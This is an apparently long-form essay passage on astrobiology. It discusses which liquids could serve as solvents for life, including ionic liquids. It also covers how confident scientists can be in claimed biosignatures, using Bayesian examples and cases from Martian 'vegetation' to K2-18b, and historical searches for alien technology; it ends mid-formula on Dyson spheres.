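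**Sulfuric acid** might be a solvent for life, although people had ruled it out because it turns sugar into black carbon. It would destroy RNA and our other molecules that contain sugar, but in experiments the bases of DNA and 19 of the 20 amino acids in proteins survived in it for months. It also splits into ions much more readily than water, reaching about 10,000 times the concentration at room temperature, and cells could use these ions to store energy. Sulfuric acid forms the clouds of Venus, but it can collect on a planet in concentrated form only where there is hardly any water. Nobody has yet shown that enough different molecules survive in it to support a whole metabolism.

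Ammonia has long been a favourite alternative to water, and its chemistry is nearly as suitable, but it probably never forms a sea of its own. Sunlight splits it into hydrogen and nitrogen, which do not easily recombine. It also mixes completely with water, which is more common, so most ammonia would end up dissolved in a watery ocean. According to Bains and colleagues, ammonia would need to be at least ten times as abundant as water to act as the solvent. A layer of ice would not protect an ammonia ocean for long, because frozen ammonia sinks in liquid ammonia, and the liquid would gradually escape to the surface.

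**Carbon dioxide** becomes liquid only under pressure. Small amounts of the liquid exist in sediments on Earth's sea floor, and models suggest that a cold planet with a dense atmosphere could have an ocean of it. The "yes" for its occurrence is therefore based mostly on models, and Bains and colleagues say this needs more work. Liquid carbon dioxide dissolves many oily substances but not sugars or metal salts, and it hardly reacts with anything.

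**Methane** forms lakes on Titan, together with ethane. The obvious objection is the cold. Bains and colleagues note that typical metabolic reactions slow down by a factor of two to four for every 10 degrees of cooling. With a factor of three, cooling from 25 °C to Titan's temperature of about −179 °C would slow them by

3^(204/10) ≈ 5 billion,

so a reaction that takes one second at 25 °C would take about 170 years. But this is a calculation about *our* reactions. Organisms on Earth grow at fairly similar rates at −15 °C and at 122 °C because their chemistry has adapted, and some compounds too unstable to exist at room temperature react at a moderate speed in extreme cold. The objection that carries more weight is that hardly anything dissolves in liquid methane. Chemists have found no polymer, or long-chain molecule, that does.

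Each verdict now has its own reason, so evidence can change one without affecting the rest. An astronomer could reverse the verdict on ammonia by finding a planet with an ammonia sea, and a chemist could reverse the one on methane by finding suitable polymers that dissolve in it. In 2015, researchers proposed that small nitrogen-containing molecules could form membranes in very cold liquids, and others disputed this in 2020. People can argue usefully about a specific claim like this, but not about a general feeling that life needs water.

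The criteria cover only how life could continue, not how it could begin, so a liquid might meet all four and still never give rise to life. Bains and colleagues left out the origin of life because scientists do not agree on how or where it began even on Earth.

### Liquid salts

Ionic liquids, which are salts that melt below 100 °C, seemed to meet every criterion except occurring naturally. Table salt has small ions that pack neatly into crystals and melts at about 800 °C, but many ionic liquids have large, irregular ions that pack badly. Ionic liquids hardly evaporate, even in a vacuum. Bains and colleagues thought in 2024 that they were unlikely to occur naturally, because all the known examples were complex synthetic products.

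The three of them then tested this with other researchers. In *Warm, water-depleted rocky exoplanets with surface ionic liquids*, Agrawal, Seager and colleagues (2025) started with materials that a planet might have. They dissolved organic compounds containing nitrogen, such as the amino acid glycine and the bases of DNA, in concentrated sulfuric acid. The acid gave the organic molecules a positive charge and left negative hydrogen sulfate ions. When they warmed the mixture to about 100 °C at very low pressure, the excess acid evaporated and a thick liquid salt remained. Infrared and magnetic resonance measurements confirmed its identity.

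They also put glycine powder on one of two pieces of basalt, a common volcanic rock. They poured hot acid over both and left them at about 80 °C in a near-vacuum. After 24 hours the acid had completely evaporated from the bare rock, but the rock with glycine still held an ionic liquid. Similar mixtures also formed ionic liquids on basalt at room temperature and pressure.

The experiments show that ionic liquids can form from plausible ingredients, but not that they occur on any planet. Nobody has found one on another body in the Solar System. Agrawal and colleagues point out that organic compounds exist on every solid body where anyone has specifically looked for them, but in most cases nobody has measured their concentration. Thinly scattered organic matter is very different from a heap of pure glycine. Nobody knows whether the liquids could survive long exposure to radiation, either. The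 only natural example known on Earth comes from an ant, which cleans off a rival species' venom with its own formic acid and so turns the venom into an ionic liquid.

In MIT's *Planets without water could still produce certain liquids, a new study finds*, Agrawal says that including ionic liquids could greatly enlarge the habitable zone for rocky planets. That follows only if a liquid is enough to make a planet habitable. It may not be, which is why there are three other criteria.

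Seager, Bains and colleagues (2026), in *Ionic Liquid Biospheres*, therefore surveyed published tests of 52 proteins in 109 ionic liquids containing little or no water. Although these proteins evolved in water, 71% kept their folded shape, and 65% of the enzymes still measurably sped up reactions. By contrast, a 2024 study that Agrawal and colleagues cite found that even pairs of linked amino acids are generally unstable in concentrated sulfuric acid.

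But the percentages do not show how well proteins would work in a typical ionic liquid. Most of the earlier studies came from industrial research, where chemists have good reason to choose liquids that suit their enzymes. Many of those liquids also contain complex synthetic ions that a planet is unlikely to produce. The liquids Agrawal's team made are strongly acidic, so results from milder liquids may not apply to them.

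Despite its title, the 2026 paper presents a hypothesis. Nobody has shown that membranes can assemble themselves in ionic liquids, that DNA or RNA can copy itself there, or that a metabolism can run there. Seager and colleagues list these as experiments still to do. Their closest biological precedent is a group of "resurrection" plants, which survive drying out using thick mixtures of sugars, acids and amino acids in their cells. Researchers have no direct proof that these mixtures form a separate liquid inside living cells, and the plants resume normal metabolism only when water returns.

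The work also shows why it helps to give a reason for each criterion. Bains and colleagues had required a natural source of the solvent because an organism that made its own might dry out and have no way to replace it. An ionic liquid hardly evaporates, so this reason mostly no longer applies, and an organism might manage with what it makes itself. *Beyond Brines* (Iakubivskyi, Seager and Pętkowski, 2026) proposes looking for natural sources anyway. It suggests that iron-based ionic liquids may exist on Mars, which has suitable ingredients and where an instrument on the Perseverance rover could detect them. Whether such liquids could support life is still unexplored.

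### What one biosphere can teach

Research on solvents bears on a dispute between Carol Cleland and Carlos Mariscal about whether one example of life can support general conclusions. Cleland holds that one example cannot support a general theory of life. She compares biologists to someone trying to work out what mammals are from zebras alone, who might choose stripes and hooves and overlook mammary glands because only half the zebras have them. She also cites the alchemists, who classed nitric acid and a mixture of acids called *aqua regia* as kinds of water because all of them were clear liquids that dissolved things. Studying what these "waters" had in common could not have revealed that water is H₂O.

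Mariscal replies that the zebra example is the wrong test. Mammals form a group because of their shared ancestry, so nobody should expect to derive their features from general principles. Someone studying zebras could still work out why an animal that runs on open ground has legs of about equal length, and expect the same of similar animals under similar pressures. He proposes judging a generalisation by its justification. It can apply to all life only if that justification doesn't depend on accidents of Earth's history.

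He contrasts two claims about heredity. The first is that all life uses our genetic code, the scheme by which triplets of DNA units stand for amino acids. Nearly all organisms share this code, perhaps because they inherited it and any large change would have garbled proteins they depended on. Life with another ancestor could have a different code. The second claim is that all life stores hereditary information in discrete units, as writing does with letters. Photocopies of photocopies pick up specks until nobody can read them, and any form of inheritance without discrete units would accumulate errors in the same way. The second claim has a much better chance of being universal because this reason does not depend on anything specific to Earth.

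Surface-to-volume limits are Mariscal's strongest case, but they also show how little such a principle settles. Suppose a spherical cell of radius *r* lives on a nutrient that drifts in through still liquid. The most it can take in is 4π*DCr*, where *D* measures how fast the nutrient spreads and *C* is its concentration far from the cell. If each unit of volume uses the nutrient at a rate *q*, the cell needs 4π*r*³*q*/3. Its need grows faster than its supply, and the two are equal when

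*r* = √(3*DC*/*q*).

On any planet, a cell above a certain size would starve, but that size depends on the liquid and on the organism's metabolism. One industrial ionic liquid in Seager and colleagues' survey is about 350 times as viscous as water. If nutrients spread 350 times more slowly in it, the largest possible cell has about a nineteenth of the radius of the largest in water (√350 ≈ 19). If the cell's metabolism is also 350 times slower, it can be as large as one in water.

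Organisms can also get around the limit. The bacterium *Thiomargarita magnifica* grows to about a centimetre long, but a large sac fills most of it, leaving only a thin living layer near the surface. Mariscal is right that the limit applies everywhere. Cleland could accept this without giving up her main point, since the same geometry applies to a droplet that is not alive.

Mariscal's test helps to sort claims about life's solvent by whether they depend on how life happened to develop on Earth. Life needs a fluid because of how molecules move, and it cannot live in molten rock because almost all molecules break apart at those temperatures, so neither of these claims depends on that history. The claim that the solvent must take part in metabolism does depend on it, as Bains and colleagues admit. The claim that the solvent must be water fails the test unless chemists can show that nothing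 else would work, and they have tried very few of the possibilities.

Cleland's warning applies more strongly here than to cell size. "Solvent for life" could be a category like the alchemists' waters. It may group liquids by features that seem important because our cells rely on them. Chemists can test whether each liquid meets the criteria, but those tests will not show whether the criteria are right.

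Finding a second, independent form of life would help answer the question. A single organism that lived without water would prove that water is not necessary. One that used water would be weaker evidence that water is necessary, because water is so common that life might use it often even if other liquids worked equally well. That evidence would be weaker still if people had searched only in wet places, and NASA's strategy in the Solar System has been to "follow the water".

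## Claims to have detected life, and explanations nobody had thought of

Scientists have several times reported signs of life beyond Earth. They usually observe something that life could produce, find that no known non-living process accounts for it, and conclude that life is probably the cause. This reasoning depends on how complete the list of known non-living processes is. It cannot rule out an unconceived alternative, which is an explanation that fits the evidence but that nobody has yet thought of.

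The philosopher Kyle Stanford described this problem for science in general in *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006). He argued that past scientists often accepted a theory because they had rejected every rival they could think of. Nobody had yet thought of the theory that later replaced it, even though that theory also fitted the evidence they had. Stanford accepts that people can sometimes be confident they have considered all the plausible explanations. For example, a mechanic looking at a car that won't start knows most of the ways cars fail.

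Vickers, Cowie and colleagues (2023), in *Confidence of Life Detection*, argue that astrobiologists can rarely identify life by ruling out the alternatives, because research on how non-living processes imitate life has barely begun. Ruling out the known imitations is hard, and doing so doesn't show how many unknown ones remain. For instance, scientists once knew of no non-living way for oxygen to build up in a planet's atmosphere, but now they know several.

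Having only one example of a living planet adds to the difficulty. The claim that only life makes a certain gas usually means that only life makes it *on Earth*, which is little evidence of what could make it on a planet with a different atmosphere.

### Vegetation on Mars

In 1957 the American astronomer William Sinton reported that Mars reflected unusually little infrared light at certain wavelengths near 3.5 micrometres. Carbon-hydrogen bonds, which plants contain, absorb light at those wavelengths. Many astronomers already suspected that the planet's dark areas, which seemed to change with the seasons, were vegetation. Sinton wrote that his evidence made it "extremely likely that plant life exists on Mars". In 1959 he considered and rejected carbonate minerals as another explanation, and concluded that organic molecules were the most probable cause.

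In 1965 a group of chemists attributed the signal to water vapour on Mars that contained deuterium, the heavy form of hydrogen. Soon afterwards other researchers, including Sinton himself, traced the vapour to the Earth's atmosphere, which light from Mars has to cross to reach a telescope on the ground.

Chemists had known about deuterium since the early 1930s, so the correct explanation needed no new chemistry. Sinton had rejected a mineral on Mars as the alternative, but the true cause was in the air above his telescope. Vickers and colleagues think his conclusion was too hasty and quote the historian Steven Dick's judgement that preconceived ideas had influenced Sinton.

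### The meteorite from Antarctica

The case for life in ALH84001, a Martian meteorite found in Antarctica in 1984, was more careful. In 1996 David McKay of NASA and his colleagues reported features including carbonate grains, organic molecules, tiny magnetite crystals like those some bacteria make, and microscopic shapes resembling fossil bacteria. They accepted that each feature could be explained without life, but argued that life was the best explanation for all of them together.

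Whether such a combination is strong evidence depends on how the features are related. Arthur, Nicholson and Mayne (2025), in *Life on the Edge*, give the rule for two signs of life, *B*₁ and *B*₂:

P(*B*₁ and *B*₂ | no life) = P(*B*₁ | no life) × P(*B*₂ | *B*₁, no life).

The vertical bar means "given". Suppose, with invented figures, that each of four features has a 1 in 10 chance of arising without life. If they arise independently, the chance of all four is 1 in 10,000. But if one non-living process produces all four, a rock with the first feature will almost certainly have the others, and the chance of all four stays close to 1 in 10.

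Researchers gradually found processes of this kind. In 2001 a team showed that one fairly simple inorganic process could produce the meteorite's carbonates and magnetite together. In 2022 another team attributed the supposed traces of life to reactions between water and rock on early Mars. Each feature had a possible non-living explanation in 1996, but researchers took another 26 years to work out how they fitted together.

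These failures show that lifeless planets can produce convincing imitations of life, including some that experts do not foresee. They do not show that elimination would fail on a planet that had life, because if Mars has always been lifeless, every claim of life there must be wrong, however good the method.

### How much an unknown cause matters

Bayes's rule shows how much this should affect anyone's confidence. If *L* is the claim that a planet has life and *E* is the evidence, then

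P(*L* | *E*) = P(*L*) × P(*E* | *L*) / [P(*L*) × P(*E* | *L*) + P(no *L*) × P(*E* | no *L*)].

P(*L*) is the prior probability of life, and P(*L* | *E*) is the posterior probability. P(*E* | *L*) is the chance of seeing the evidence if there is life, and P(*E* | no *L*) is the chance of seeing it if there is none.

Suppose the prior is 1% and life always produces the signal. If only 0.1% of lifeless planets produce it too, the posterior is

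0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.001) ≈ 91%.

If 20% of lifeless planets produce it, the posterior is

0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.2) ≈ 5%.

Among 100,000 such planets, 1,000 would have life and show the signal. In the first case, 99 lifeless planets would also show it, and in the second case, 19,800 would.

Even a modest suspicion that an unknown cause exists makes a large difference to the posterior probability of life. Suppose the known causes produce the signal on 0.1% of lifeless planets, and there is a 10% chance that an unknown process produces it on another 20%. P(*E* | no *L*) is then 0.1% + 10% × 20% = 2.1%, and the posterior falls from 91% to about 32%.

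Errors about what life would do matter much less here. If life produced the signal only half the time, the posterior would fall from 91% to 83%. The prior matters a great deal, but it depends on how often life arises, which is a separate question.

Vickers and colleagues doubt that anyone can responsibly assign a value to P(*E* | no *L*) while the search for non-living causes has barely started. Choosing 50% to express ignorance would give a posterior of 2%, but nothing supports 50% over any other figure. If every value from 0 to 100% is allowed, the posterior can be anything from 1%, the prior, to 100%.

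Arthur and colleagues are somewhat more hopeful. They think scientists can estimate P(*E* | no *L*) by modelling lifeless planets, because physics is the same everywhere, whereas there are few limits on what alien life might do. They therefore recommend looking for signs that a lifeless planet would hardly ever produce, even if most planets with life lack them too. Their extreme example is a radio signal containing the first 100 binary digits of π. But a model of a lifeless planet includes only the processes its makers thought to include, so it can't fully answer Vickers and colleagues.

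### A gas on K2-18b

K2-18b is a planet about 124 light years away with 8.6 times Earth's mass. In April 2025 a team led by Nikku Madhusudhan at Cambridge reported signs of dimethyl sulfide (DMS), or the related dimethyl disulfide, in James Webb Space Telescope observations of its atmosphere. The University of Cambridge said that only living things, mainly marine microbes, produce these gases on Earth. It called the result the strongest evidence yet for life outside the Solar System, but added that an unknown chemical process might be responsible.

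The University of Cambridge also said there was a 0.3% probability that the result had occurred by chance. This figure covers only random noise in the measurements. It is not P(*E* | no *L*), because faults in the instrument, other molecules that absorb similar light, or DMS from a non-living source could also produce the result without life. Using it as P(*E* | no *L*) with a prior of 1% would wrongly give a 77% probability of life.

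The first of these has become more likely since 2025. Some critics had found no significant features in the data, and others suspected the instrument. *A Homogeneous Survey of JWST MIRI Transmission Spectra of 10 Exoplanets* (Binet, Madhusudhan and colleagues, 2026) therefore compared K2-18b with nine other planets observed with the same instrument. It found hints of complex molecules on K2-18b and two other fairly cool planets between Earth and Neptune in size, but not on the seven hotter or larger planets, which a fault in the instrument should also have affected. However, the comparison rests on a single observation of each planet.

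It remains unclear which molecule is responsible. Binet and colleagues measured how much each of more than 150 molecules improved the fit. In the two versions of the K2-18b data that Madhusudhan's team had prepared, chloroethane improved it most, and the data favoured chloroethane over DMS by a factor of about three to five. When other researchers processed the same observations differently, 2-butene or ethyl mercaptan ranked highest. DMS was one of only three molecules that passed the threshold in all five versions, so it is still a candidate.

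Four newer observations at shorter wavelengths have not strengthened the case for DMS. *A water-rich interior in the temperate sub-Neptune K2-18 b* (Hu, Bello-Arufe and colleagues, 2025), which Madhusudhan co-authored, reports clear detections of methane and carbon dioxide but only marginal signs of DMS. These signs fell below about two sigma unless the model included an unusually strong haze. In 2019, astronomers using the Hubble telescope had already mistaken methane absorption on this planet for water vapour.

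Even a certain detection of DMS would not show that life produced it. Before the announcement, researchers had found DMS in a comet and made it in a laboratory without life. Hu and colleagues calculate that it may also form without life in a thick, hydrogen-rich atmosphere. In *Three outstanding physical questions for K2-18 b and other temperate sub-Neptunes*, Tsai, Ferrari and colleagues (2026) consider it highly unlikely that detectable amounts would build up this way, because sunlight destroys the gas too quickly.

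Tsai and colleagues set an upper limit on how much DMS three reactions with unknown rates could produce. They assumed that every collision between the right molecules led to a reaction, which is about as fast as such reactions can go. DMS reached about 10 parts per million, near the bottom of the range that Madhusudhan's team had reported, only when all three reactions ran at this maximum rate. The limit does not cover reactions on ice or dust, where the comet's DMS may have formed, although any source would have to replace the gas as fast as sunlight destroys it.

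They also worked out what else astronomers should see if an ocean on K2-18b were releasing DMS into a thin atmosphere. Sunlight would turn some of the DMS into carbon disulfide and help produce acetylene, both in amounts that telescopes might detect. If astronomers make better observations and don't find these gases, that version of the biological explanation is wrong.

K2-18b's ocean is also in doubt. *Elemental Abundances of Cool Stars* (2026) reports that recent studies generally favour the view that K2-18b is a small, gas-rich planet like Neptune rather than a habitable one, though *A Hycean Interpretation of K2-18b Supported by Photochemical Atmospheric Compositional* (2026) argues for an ocean under a hydrogen atmosphere.

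*The Mid-Infrared Transmission Spectrum of the Temperate Sub-Neptune TOI-270 d* (2026) reports that one of the two similar planets shows absorption that the usual atmospheric chemistry does not predict. Finding similar unexplained absorption on all three planets makes it more likely that they share some non-living chemistry nobody has worked out yet, unless life is common on such planets.

### Spots in a Martian mudstone

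The Perseverance rover's finding is at an earlier stage, and NASA has made a more modest claim about it. Space Daily's *In an ancient Martian river channel, Perseverance drilled into a mudstone* (2026) explains that the rover drilled into a rock called Cheyava Falls and found organic carbon and small mineral "leopard spots". On Earth, microbes can leave such patterns when they consume organic matter. In September 2025 NASA announced that the sample contained a potential biosignature.

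The spots contain an iron phosphate and an iron sulfide. Non-living reactions can make both minerals, but those known to make the sulfide generally need heat or acid, and the rock shows little sign of either. Organic matter might drive the reactions slowly at low temperatures. Scientists have considered this explanation but have not tested it thoroughly, and no laboratory can run an experiment for the millions of years the reactions might take.

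In June 2026 the rover's scientists confirmed that the surrounding rocks contain macromolecular carbon, large networks of carbon atoms (Thompson, 2026, *NASA Mars rover finds record-breaking trove of organic molecules*). This is weak evidence for life, because meteorites contain such carbon too. Inyama (2026), in *A Mars rover found organic carbon just sitting on a rock*, reports that the molecules could have come from life or from ordinary chemistry, and that only samples returned to Earth can determine which.

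The sample is still on Mars. Bringing it back would allow far better tests, but they might not give a quick answer. ALH84001 took 26 years to explain, even though it was in laboratories on Earth the whole time.

### Rival scales of confidence

Researchers have proposed several ways to tell the public how sure they are. In 2021 James Green, then NASA's chief scientist, and his colleagues published the Confidence of Life Detection (CoLD) scale. A claim moves up the scale as scientists complete these steps:

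1. Detect a signal that life can produce.
2. Rule out contamination.
3. Show that life could produce the signal in that environment.
4. Show that all *known* non-living sources are implausible there.
5. Detect a second, independent sign of life.
6. Rule out other explanations that people proposed after the announcement.
7. Observe behaviour that the biological explanation predicts.

Vickers and colleagues object that level 4 can mean either high or low confidence. If many teams have spent decades looking for non-living causes and have ruled out every one they found, life may be the only plausible explanation left. But a claim can also reach level 4 when nobody has seriously looked, even though there may then be only one or two known causes to rule out, and ruling them out means almost nothing.

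Their example is a planet with plenty of both oxygen and methane, which destroy each other, so something must keep replacing them. On Earth, life does this. Volcanoes on another planet might release a lot of methane, but some researchers think they would also release carbon monoxide, which would point to a volcanic source because few non-living processes remove it. That argument again depends on a list of known processes, here the ones that remove carbon monoxide.

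Level 6 partly answers the objection, since it requires scientists to address explanations proposed after the announcement. But a claim can reach Level 6 quickly if few explanations have been proposed, so reaching it also depends on how hard people have looked for them.

A large group of astrobiologists published a different framework in 2022. Its five questions are whether the signal is authentic, whether scientists have identified it correctly, whether non-living sources exist, whether life would be likely to produce it in that environment, and whether there is independent evidence. Scientists can take the questions in any order and return to them, which suits K2-18b, where work on all five is going on at once. But the framework gives no overall level of confidence, and the US National Academies noted in a review that the questions might just describe how scientists already work.

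Vickers and colleagues propose keeping the five questions as a guide to research and borrowing a scale of confidence from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). The panel rates a statement by how strong the evidence is and how far experts agree, then combines the two ratings on a grid to get a level of confidence from low to very high. A committee would rate claims of life in the same way. If experts had not yet had time to examine a claim, the committee would say it was too early to rate it.

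They try this on a 2016 claim that 3.7-billion-year-old rocks in Greenland contained stromatolites, layered structures that microbes build. The discoverers ruled out a non-living origin because known processes did not explain what they saw. In 2018 another team showed how deformation and chemical changes in the rock could have produced the structures, and the dispute continues. The grid would have given this claim no rating at first, and then a low one. The rating for ALH84001 would have started low and fallen further.

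### When everyone has the same blind spot

Both cases are favourable tests of the grid, because sceptics soon came forward. The grid does worse when nobody thinks of the alternative. Before 1995, nearly all astronomers agreed that giant planets orbit far from their stars, and a committee using the grid could easily have reported high confidence in this. It might have rated the evidence as weak because it came from one planetary system, but only if its members had seen that as a problem.

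Vickers and colleagues consider whether astrobiologists as a group may be overconfident. They reply that some scientists are more cautious than others, so doubts will show up as disagreement. They also recommend more contact with historians and philosophers, who know about earlier mistakes. Such contact would help a committee remember that there may be explanations nobody has thought of, but it would not show how likely they are in a particular case.

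Agreement among experts is better evidence when they have searched for other explanations in different ways. The searches of a hundred chemists who all learned the same reactions do not amount to a hundred independent searches. The grid records how many experts agree but not what they did to look for other explanations. Vickers and colleagues criticise CoLD for leaving out the extent of the search, but they make it only an implicit part of rating the evidence.

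A committee could report separately on the search for imitations of life, saying which conditions researchers had tested and when they last found a new imitation. If they were still finding new ones every few years, the list of known imitations would clearly be incomplete.

Gillen (2025), in *Ascertaining the Uncertainty in Astrobiology*, would call something a biosignature only when life is a known possible explanation and scientists have reasonably explored and ruled out the potential non-living causes. Anything less would be a "potential biosignature", which is NASA's term for the Martian spots and would also fit the signal from K2-18b. People will disagree about how much exploration is reasonable, but that is the right question to debate.

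### Signs meant to work for any kind of life

DMS and the Martian minerals attract attention because they are associated with life on Earth. "Agnostic" biosignatures are supposed to reveal life without assuming that it resembles ours. One example is the assembly index, which Lee Cronin, Sara Walker and their colleagues use to measure a molecule's complexity. It is the smallest number of steps needed to build the molecule by joining parts, if parts already made can be reused.

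Strings of letters show how the count works. Building ABABABAB takes three steps: joining A and B, joining two copies of AB, and joining two copies of ABAB. ABCDEFGH is the same length but takes seven steps because it has no repeated parts. Chance reactions might occasionally make one molecule with a high index, but are very unlikely to make many identical copies. Cronin and Walker therefore regard many copies of such a molecule as a sign of life or its products.

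In 2021 their group tested this and found molecules with an index above about 15 only in samples that came from living things. But all the living samples came from Earth's single family of life, and the non-living ones covered only a small part of what lifeless chemistry can make. In 2024 the mineralogist Robert Hazen and his colleagues calculated that some structures in minerals would also have an index above 15.

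In *The Problem with Agnostic Biosignatures*, Cleland (2022) objects that no biosignature is truly agnostic, because the people who design them know only one example of life. She thinks the label "agnostic" hides this limitation, so researchers may dismiss an unfamiliar organism as non-living when it fails the test. Her examples show how easily people fit strange things into familiar categories. Astronomers had recorded Uranus as a star before William Herschel noticed its disc and motion, and Herschel then took it for a comet. Biologists believed all viruses were tiny, so they first classified giant viruses as small bacteria, which delayed the discovery of giant viruses by ten years.

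The objection applies to some parts of the assembly index more than others. Counting steps does not depend on Earth's life, and neither does the argument that chance rarely makes many copies of something complicated. But the threshold of 15 comes from samples on Earth, and the assumption that life makes complex molecules in large numbers is based on the one example we have. A negative result would therefore not show that life was absent, though a positive result might be informative about unfamiliar life.

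Broader tests for life can also produce more false alarms. Arthur and colleagues mention chemical disequilibrium, a mixture of gases that should have reacted with each other, as a possible sign of many kinds of life, but it can also occur on lifeless planets. Researchers using tests that make fewer assumptions about life still need a good account of what lifeless processes can produce.

Cleland would instead look for anomalies, using a loose set of features typical of life on Earth or rare in non-living things. An anomaly would be a reason to investigate further, but not yet evidence of life. This avoids concluding too quickly that something unexplained is alive, but researchers would still eventually have to decide whether they had looked hard enough for another explanation.

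### Visitors from other stars

Claims about technosignatures use the same argument, inferring that something with no known natural cause is probably an artefact. In 2017 astronomers discovered 'Oumuamua, the first object from another planetary system seen passing through ours. As it moved away from the Sun, it slowed down slightly less than it would have under gravity alone, as if something were pushing it outwards. Escaping gas often pushes comets in this way, but astronomers saw no gas or dust around 'Oumuamua. In 2018 the astronomers Shmuel Bialy and Avi Loeb suggested that it might be a very thin object pushed by sunlight, possibly an artificial sail.

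Other researchers later proposed natural explanations, including that 'Oumuamua was a fragment of frozen nitrogen, or that its water ice released trapped hydrogen. None is generally accepted, and 'Oumuamua is now too far away for anyone to check. But astronomers have since found "dark comets" in the Solar System, which also accelerate without a visible cloud of gas or dust. So when they called 'Oumuamua unlike any known comet, they were comparing it with a list that was incomplete even for our own system.

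Gillen attributes the dispute largely to different prior probabilities. Suppose two astronomers agree that an artefact would certainly look like 'Oumuamua and that a natural object has a 1% chance of doing so. If one starts with a 10% probability that such a visitor is artificial, the evidence raises that probability to 92%. If the other starts with one in a million, the same evidence raises it to only about one in 10,000. Gillen thinks such disagreement may benefit astrobiology, where the basic probabilities are so uncertain.

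The third known interstellar object, 3I/ATLAS, arrived in 2025. Loeb listed several odd features and suggested that it might be technology, though he thought a natural comet more likely. One odd feature was that its path lay within five degrees of the plane in which the planets orbit. The chance of this for a randomly tilted orbit is 1 − cos 5°, or about 0.4%.

That figure is hard to interpret because nobody had chosen the feature in advance. Suppose an object has 100 unrelated properties, each with a 1% chance of looking remarkable. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%, so a long enough list of properties will usually include something odd. Unlike 'Oumuamua, 3I/ATLAS also had a visible cloud of gas and dust, so the obvious explanation, that it was a comet, was enough.

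## Alien technology modelled on human technology

People who imagine alien technology often choose something that humans have just built or expect to build soon. In the 1890s they imagined canals, around 1900 radio messages, and in the 1960s an ever-growing use of energy. In 2018, eight years after the first spacecraft travelled by solar sail, Bialy and Loeb suggested that 'Oumuamua might be a sail pushed by sunlight. Such guesses may be right, but they need reasons that would still hold if human history had gone differently.

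### Canals on Mars

In 1877 the Italian astronomer Giovanni Schiaparelli reported a network of lines on Mars and called them *canali*. As Djorgovski recounts, he meant "channels", but translators wrote "canals". The American astronomer Percival Lowell took the translation literally. He founded an observatory in Arizona to study the lines and published his case in *Mars* (1895), which he summed up in four points:

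1. Conditions on Mars do not rule out life.
2. Mars has very little water, so intelligent inhabitants would have to irrigate their land.
3. A network of lines covers the planet and looks just as an irrigation system would.
4. Dark spots appear where irrigated land should be, and they change with the seasons as crops would.

Lowell admitted that all this might be coincidence but thought that "the probability points the other way".

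The Suez Canal opened in 1869, and the Kiel Canal opened in the year Lowell's book was published. A French company spent most of the 1880s digging at Panama. Canals may have come to Lowell's mind as easily as cats and dogs came to the minds of Ward's students. That would explain where Lowell got the idea, but it wouldn't show that the idea was wrong.

Lowell was right that Mars is dry and has ice at its poles. But his second point also assumes that Martians farm, and that they would rather move water across a planet than live near the ice. In 1907 the naturalist Alfred Russel Wallace replied that water in such canals would evaporate in the desert long before it arrived, so building them would be the work of "a body of madmen". Wallace also judged Martians by human engineering, but he considered whether the canals would work instead of relying mainly on their appearance, as Lowell had.

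The third point failed completely, because the lines do not exist. The British astronomer Walter Maunder suspected this and tested it in 1903 with Joseph Evans, headmaster of the Royal Hospital School in Greenwich. They had boys sitting at different distances copy a disc with Mars-like markings but no canals. Boys near the front saw the small details, but some farther back, who could only just detect the markings, drew straight lines. Maunder concluded that the eye joins up details too small to see separately, and that astronomers who drew canals had honestly drawn what they saw.

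The experiment proved that observers can draw canals that aren't there, but not that Lowell had done so. The French astronomer Camille Flammarion reported that boys in France drew no canals in a similar test. Better observations settled the question. In 1909 Eugène Antoniadi, using a larger telescope near Paris, saw irregular patches where others had drawn lines, and in the 1960s the Mariner spacecraft photographed a surface without canals.

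Lowell's reasoning would have been much stronger if the lines had been real, because straight lines thousands of kilometres long that darkened every spring would be hard to explain without engineers. His belief in Martians may have made him too sure of what he saw, but the boys had no such belief, so wishful thinking cannot fully explain why he saw lines.

### Radio signals from Mars

In 1899 the inventor Nikola Tesla picked up faint, regular signals in Colorado, and he later wrote that he might have been the first to hear one planet greet another. Around 1920 the radio pioneer Guglielmo Marconi also reported signals he thought could be Martian. According to Djorgovski, Marconi believed the Martians were sending the letter M in Morse code.

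Both men were receiving waves of a few kilohertz, which cannot reach Earth from Mars. Free electrons in a gas block radio waves below a frequency of about 9√*n* hertz, where *n* is the number of electrons per cubic metre. The ionosphere, the electrically charged layer of the upper atmosphere, has about 10¹¹ electrons per cubic metre at night, so it blocks waves below roughly 3,000 kilohertz. The Earth's magnetic field lets some very low frequencies through the ionosphere, but the thin gas between the planets, with about 5 million electrons per cubic metre near the Earth, blocks everything below about 20 kilohertz.

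Marconi reportedly argued that no station on Earth used such long waves. He had ruled out human transmitters but not lightning. Lightning produces radio waves at these frequencies, and they travel great distances beneath the ionosphere. Physicists had proposed this reflecting layer in 1902, but nobody demonstrated it until 1924. As with Sinton's vegetation, the source was probably much closer than the observer thought.

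### Choosing a frequency

In 1959 the physicists Giuseppe Cocconi and Philip Morrison asked how a civilisation would signal if it wanted strangers to notice. Radio waves travel at the speed of light and pass through interstellar dust. Between about 1 and 10,000 megahertz, they also get through an atmosphere like ours. But a receiver with one-hertz channels would have 10 billion of them to check in that range, so the sender would do best to choose a frequency the receiver had a reason to try.

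Cocconi and Morrison proposed searching for alien signals at 1,420 megahertz, the frequency at which hydrogen atoms in space emit radio waves. Hydrogen is the most common element, so radio astronomers anywhere should know this frequency. Drake tuned to it in his first search a year later. Wright (2017), in *Doing SETI Better by Understanding Ourselves*, calls such choices Schelling points, meaning choices that people make when they cannot communicate but expect each other to choose the same thing.

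Radio waves and hydrogen behave the same way no matter who is using them. It is less certain that the hydrogen frequency is the obvious choice for a signal. Astronomers on Earth had first detected it only in 1951, and a civilisation that studied the sky differently might find another frequency more obvious. Cocconi and Morrison also assumed that there was a sender who wanted an answer. They knew that they could not estimate the chance of success, but pointed out that without a search it would be zero.

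### Shells around stars

In 1960 the physicist Freeman Dyson proposed a way to search for alien societies that does not depend on their sending signals. He imagined a society whose population and industry grow by 1% a year. After less than 3,000 years, both would be a trillion times larger, and the society would need all its star's light. Dyson calculated that the material in Jupiter could form a shell two or three metres thick at twice the Earth's distance from the Sun. Taking Jupiter apart would use as much energy as the Sun gives off in 800 years. He later explained that he meant a swarm of separate objects, but people still call the idea a Dyson sphere.

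Energy that a society uses ends up as heat, and the shell has to radiate that heat into space. If the star's power is *L* and the shell's radius is *R*, its temperature is

*T* = (*L* / 4π*R*²σ)^(1/4),

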